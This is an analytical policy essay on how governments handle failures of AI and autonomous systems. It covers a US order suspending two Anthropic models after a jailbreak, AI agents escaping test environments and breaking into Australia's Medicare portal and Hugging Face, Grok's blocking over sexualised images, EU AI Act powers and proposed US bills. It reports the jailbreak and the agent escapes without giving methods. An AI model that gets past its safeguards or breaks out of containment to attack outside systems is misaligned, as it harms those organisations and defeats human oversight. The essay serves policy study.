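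Since 2016 NHTSA has assigned each manufacturer to one division of its defects office. If a staff shortage causes the delays, a division that loses investigators should become slower with all of its manufacturers, large and small, while the other divisions should not. It is harder to test whether the burden of proof causes the delays, because it applies to every manufacturer. One sign would be that NHTSA moves faster when it has video of the failure, as it often would with school buses, than when it has only an owner's description.

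The most useful evidence in the school-bus case would be a simple comparison of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass stopped buses, per encounter. A lower rate for Waymo would justify keeping its cars in service, but it would not excuse the missing precautions. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters, and it could publish that number, or a rate calculated from it, when it closes the query.

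## How have governments handled failures of general-purpose AI models?

Governments have usually let general-purpose AI models stay in service after a failure. The models that the United States, Indonesia and Malaysia stopped in 2026 were back within about three weeks, on terms that officials and the companies worked out largely in private. No American agency issues permits for such models, so officials can't respond to a failure by narrowing or suspending a permit. When the US government stopped two models in June 2026, it used export law.

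### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had safeguards to keep the public from using that ability. The most important were *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and relied more on limits on who could use it.

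Within three days, researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On June 12 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. In his letter he threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

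The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports the first known US use of export controls against a specific advanced model.

Officials explained their reasons afterwards, mostly through the press. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they believed Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. A senior official also said that Anthropic hadn't taken the government's concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call was only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

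In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office. He confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

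### How the models came back

Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on June 26. Anthropic could restore it to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off until July 1, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

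The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. The government could check its list of users in an afternoon, whereas Fable 5 depended on a safeguard that had just failed.

Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That rate can understate the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic might notice them. Anthropic also says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

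CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the old ones too, it is hard to see why the government needed to keep Fable 5 off the market for 18 days.

The published conditions of return are mostly promises of cooperation. Lutnick's final letter mentions an agreement that Anthropic would "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

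- to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, for testing before a broad release
- to report significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly, and share the new safeguards it builds in response
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry standard

Lutnick kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement. In effect, Anthropic now has a conditional permit, but it doesn't specify how bad the next jailbreak would have to be for the government to act again.

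Anthropic acknowledged that the fix, a new classifier, would also block more harmless programming requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about this and about blocked questions on basic biology.

### Did the shutdown do more good than harm?

How much the shutdown hindered attackers depends mainly on what the jailbreak gave access to. Anthropic gave the task from Amazon's report to other models, including five of its own older ones, two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If the jailbreak allowed nothing worse than that, the shutdown took no capability away from attackers.

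But Anthropic's test shows only that the Amazon researchers' results weren't special, not the most that someone could have achieved with the same technique. To find that out, a tester would have to try the technique on problems that weaker models can't solve. CAISI was in a position to do this, and publishing the result would do much to settle the dispute.

Stopping Fable 5 also caused fairly little disruption at first. The model was three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could return to the ones they had used the week before. The organisations using Mythos 5 for defence lost more, and the reason for stopping their model was weaker, because a way around Fable 5's safeguards hardly matters to approved users whose model already has few of them.

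Suppose a shutdown deprives users of 5 units of benefit a week, and the jailbreak would cause 100 units of harm a week if it unlocked the model's full abilities. If there is a 10% chance of that, the expected harm is 10 units a week, which exceeds the lost benefit, so the government should stop the model. Once tests have reduced the chance to 2%, the expected harm is only 2 units a week, and each further week of shutdown is a wrongful withdrawal. The order against Fable 5 is therefore easier to defend for its first few days than for its third week.

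A narrower restriction might have been better still. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all programming requests to Opus 4.8 until the fix was ready and keep Fable 5 available for everything else. This would still have inconvenienced programmers, but it wouldn't have disrupted the work of other users, such as historians and hospital administrators.

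Export law is poorly suited to this kind of restriction because it mainly governs who receives a technology. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that it was designed for things that cross borders, whereas a model like Fable 5 stays on its servers while people elsewhere use it. Whether that use counts as an export is still debated.

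### A stop and a return without a public standard

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so companies would have to stop releasing new models if one such jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model. This is a good argument against a rule that treats all jailbreaks alike. Regulators could still stop a model over a serious jailbreak, but someone would have to define what counts as serious.

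The government hasn't said. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI in general, but it considers the informal system worse, because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds and give companies a way to challenge its decisions. Members of both parties raised related worries at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. In reply to one such question, Kessler said that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more security.

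Officials can reasonably withhold the details of a jailbreak for a few weeks, because publishing them before the company has fixed it would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the standard officials use to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is. The order that took Waymo's cars off California's freeways in November 2026 also lacked a published test for when they could return, but the California DMV was applying the written definition of "imminent hazard" in its rules, and those rules gave Waymo a right to a hearing.

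Together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. It rates them on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they take to use and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first measure. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in making most jailbreaks look minor, so the government would need to test it on real cases before relying on it.

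Officially, cooperation is still voluntary. An executive order of June 2 invites companies to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Sarepta was in much the same position when the FDA asked it to stop shipping Elevidys.

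### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

Governments reacted more mildly when AI agents broke into real computer systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and obtained non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that another agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic has admitted that one of its models reached the internet during a test and attacked three outside organisations. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

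Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached Medicare. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations. But the government was responsible for some of the delay, judging by the emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Albanese said nobody was believed to have lost personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*), and the government ordered a forensic investigation.

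OpenAI's products stayed on sale in Australia throughout. A ban would have done very little good, because it would have stopped Australians from using ChatGPT but not stopped an agent in an American test environment from reaching an Australian website. The useful remedies were better containment at OpenAI and a duty to report break-ins within days. Australia could ask OpenAI for better containment but had no permit it could use to require it.

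The United States looks less consistent by comparison. It shut down Fable 5 over a demonstration in which nobody was reported to have been attacked, but took no comparable public step against either company after their agents had attacked real organisations. The government was evidently able to put pressure on a company. Even if withdrawing a product doesn't fix problems inside a laboratory, it could have used the same pressure to ask for independent checks on how both companies contain their tests.

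### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has the clearest legal powers over general-purpose models. The *EU AI Act* has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can also request that a company reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply.

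Before any of this, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue", and if the company offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This would improve on the Fable 5 settlement because breaking a binding commitment would be illegal. The AI Office, which supervises companies, describes informal technical discussions as its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This is consistent with Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, as long as companies believe that the office is prepared to take stronger action.

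The AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). President Trump has threatened the EU over its treatment of American technology companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, he warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". A timid decision by the AI Office might therefore reflect fear of the US government and have little to do with the companies' lobbying.

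So far the office has moved slowly but hasn't dropped the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents about the summer's break-ins. It judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

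### Does the law cover a laboratory accident?

The companies' best defence in Europe is that the break-ins happened during testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents.

The EU AI Act's research exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains, and an agent that has broken into someone else's server is acting in the real world. But that phrase seems to refer to planned trials with human participants, so this argument is somewhat weak. A stronger argument is that the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to manage serious risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. On this reading, the break-in itself may be exempt, but a company that sells such models in Europe still has to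 show that it had assessed the risk of a break-in. People familiar with the Commission's thinking described a similar theory to Bloomberg. The exemption would also protect the company much less if the agents were running on models already on sale.

I think the second argument ought to succeed, because otherwise a model could get the least supervision when it is riskiest. But even if it does, recalling a model from the European market wouldn't make a test environment in California any more secure. The Commission would have to ask for better containment and then find a way to check it.

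### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Blocking a model in one country makes more sense when its users cause the harm. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to the company, and complained that the company's replies described measures that relied mainly on users to report abuse.

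Malaysia restored access to Grok on January 23, after X told it that extra safeguards were in place. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after X sent a letter describing the steps it was taking to prevent misuse. Indonesia called the return conditional and said it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

Both governments acted on a recurring failure with visible victims, and people who lost access could easily use another chatbot, so the block was much easier to justify than the one on Fable 5. It also seems to have added to the pressure from other countries that led X to tighten the limits on its image tools. The weak point was again the decision to restore access, which relied heavily on the company's assurances. Officials could have tested the safeguards themselves with a few hundred requests and published how many got through, which would have been much easier than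 testing a robotaxi on a closed freeway.

### Could a regulator approve models as the FDA approves drugs?

Many of the gaps in these cases would close if companies needed approval before releasing a model, because the regulator would then have a permit to restrict. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), co-written by Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA's reputation, examines whether this would work. It defines *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take a further step, such as selling it.

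Parts of the AI industry suit this approach fairly well. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and training takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice it. A company that plans to release new models for years also has good reason to keep the regulator's trust, as drug companies do.

An AI model is much harder to define as a product than a drug, which is the same molecule for every patient. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may change how dangerous it is. They ask when a modified model should count as a new one. Fable 5 raises the same difficulty even before any customer modifies it. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and the main difference between the two is the classifiers, which Anthropic replaced in under three weeks.

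Requiring approval for every change to a classifier would force companies to leave known weaknesses unfixed while they waited, but requiring it for none would let a company win approval with strict safeguards and then relax them. A regulator could let companies tighten safeguards freely and require approval only to loosen them, but it would still have to decide how to treat customers' modifications.

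Evidence is also harder to combine when it is unclear what counts as the same product. The FDA can add up liver injuries from thousands of patients because they all took the same substance, but ten incidents involving ten differently modified versions of a model might be one recurring failure or ten unrelated ones.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-defined risks an even greater obstacle. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver and how to measure that damage, whereas advanced AI may cause some harms that nobody has thought of. Testers mostly look for dangers they can already imagine. Before 2008, for example, regulators' stress tests of financial institutions didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. In a milder example, governments, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, but someone still found a new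 way past them within three days of its release.

The other main obstacle is enforcement. A drug that fails its trials is harmless on the shelf, but thieves can steal an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for large training runs as well as for sales. The break-ins of 2026 make this question more pressing, since approval at release would have come too late to prevent them.

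Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out requiring approval for AI models. When American drug regulation began in 1906, the government could only remove products already on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof that they worked in 1962. AI regulators could learn in a similar way, starting with registration and incident reports. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that this is a dangerous way to learn about catastrophes, because the first one might be very hard to recover from.

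The process is also slow. The FDA took 30 months to withdraw Makena, and an AI company may replace its leading model several times in that period. Each new model would start with a clean record, even if it had the same fault as the old one, unless the regulator scored the whole company, as Texas does with polluters.

### Bills before Congress

None of the main American proposals had become law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else the regulator could do:

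| Proposal | Main difference | What it might have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Clear authority to stop Fable 5, but perhaps still no clear test for doing so |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | A permit to withhold from Fable 5, but little effect on accidents during testing |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against others | Officials who might have learned of the break-ins early, and a claim for the victims |

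The last column is my inference. On these descriptions, the SAFE AI Act fits the failures of 2026 best, because it applies inside the laboratory and doesn't depend on catching every fault before release. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the company's views, a risk Kwak calls cultural capture.

As with cars and robotaxis, what happens to a model already on sale would depend heavily on whether the regulator has to prove the danger before acting.

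Other American lawmakers want developers to build in a "kill switch" for emergencies. This wouldn't have made much difference in June, because the government's difficulty was deciding when to order a shutdown, and Anthropic switched two models off on the day it received the order.

### Governments with a stake in the product

The agencies that regulate robotaxis and drugs are seldom important customers of the companies they supervise. But the same government may buy general-purpose models, promote them abroad and decide whether they are safe. When the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return, its spokesman said the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Federal agencies were among the first users to regain access.

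A government that wants its own companies to win has a motive for leniency even without lobbying. But it may also treat a company more harshly after a dispute with it as a customer. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the June order could have been partly a punishment. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a quick settlement especially valuable to it.

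The evidence that the government meant the order to punish Anthropic is weak. It lifted the order in under three weeks, and it also asked OpenAI, with which it had no similar dispute, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. But OpenAI's restriction came before release and Anthropic's came after, so the government didn't treat the two companies identically.

Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, also had mixed interests, because it sells access to Claude through its cloud service and develops its own models. That is a reason for the government to publish its own test results, though it doesn't make Amazon's report wrong.

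The clearest sign of favouritism would be the government issuing no order over a similarly severe jailbreak in another company's model. Outsiders can't yet make that comparison because the government hasn't said how severe it thought this jailbreak was.
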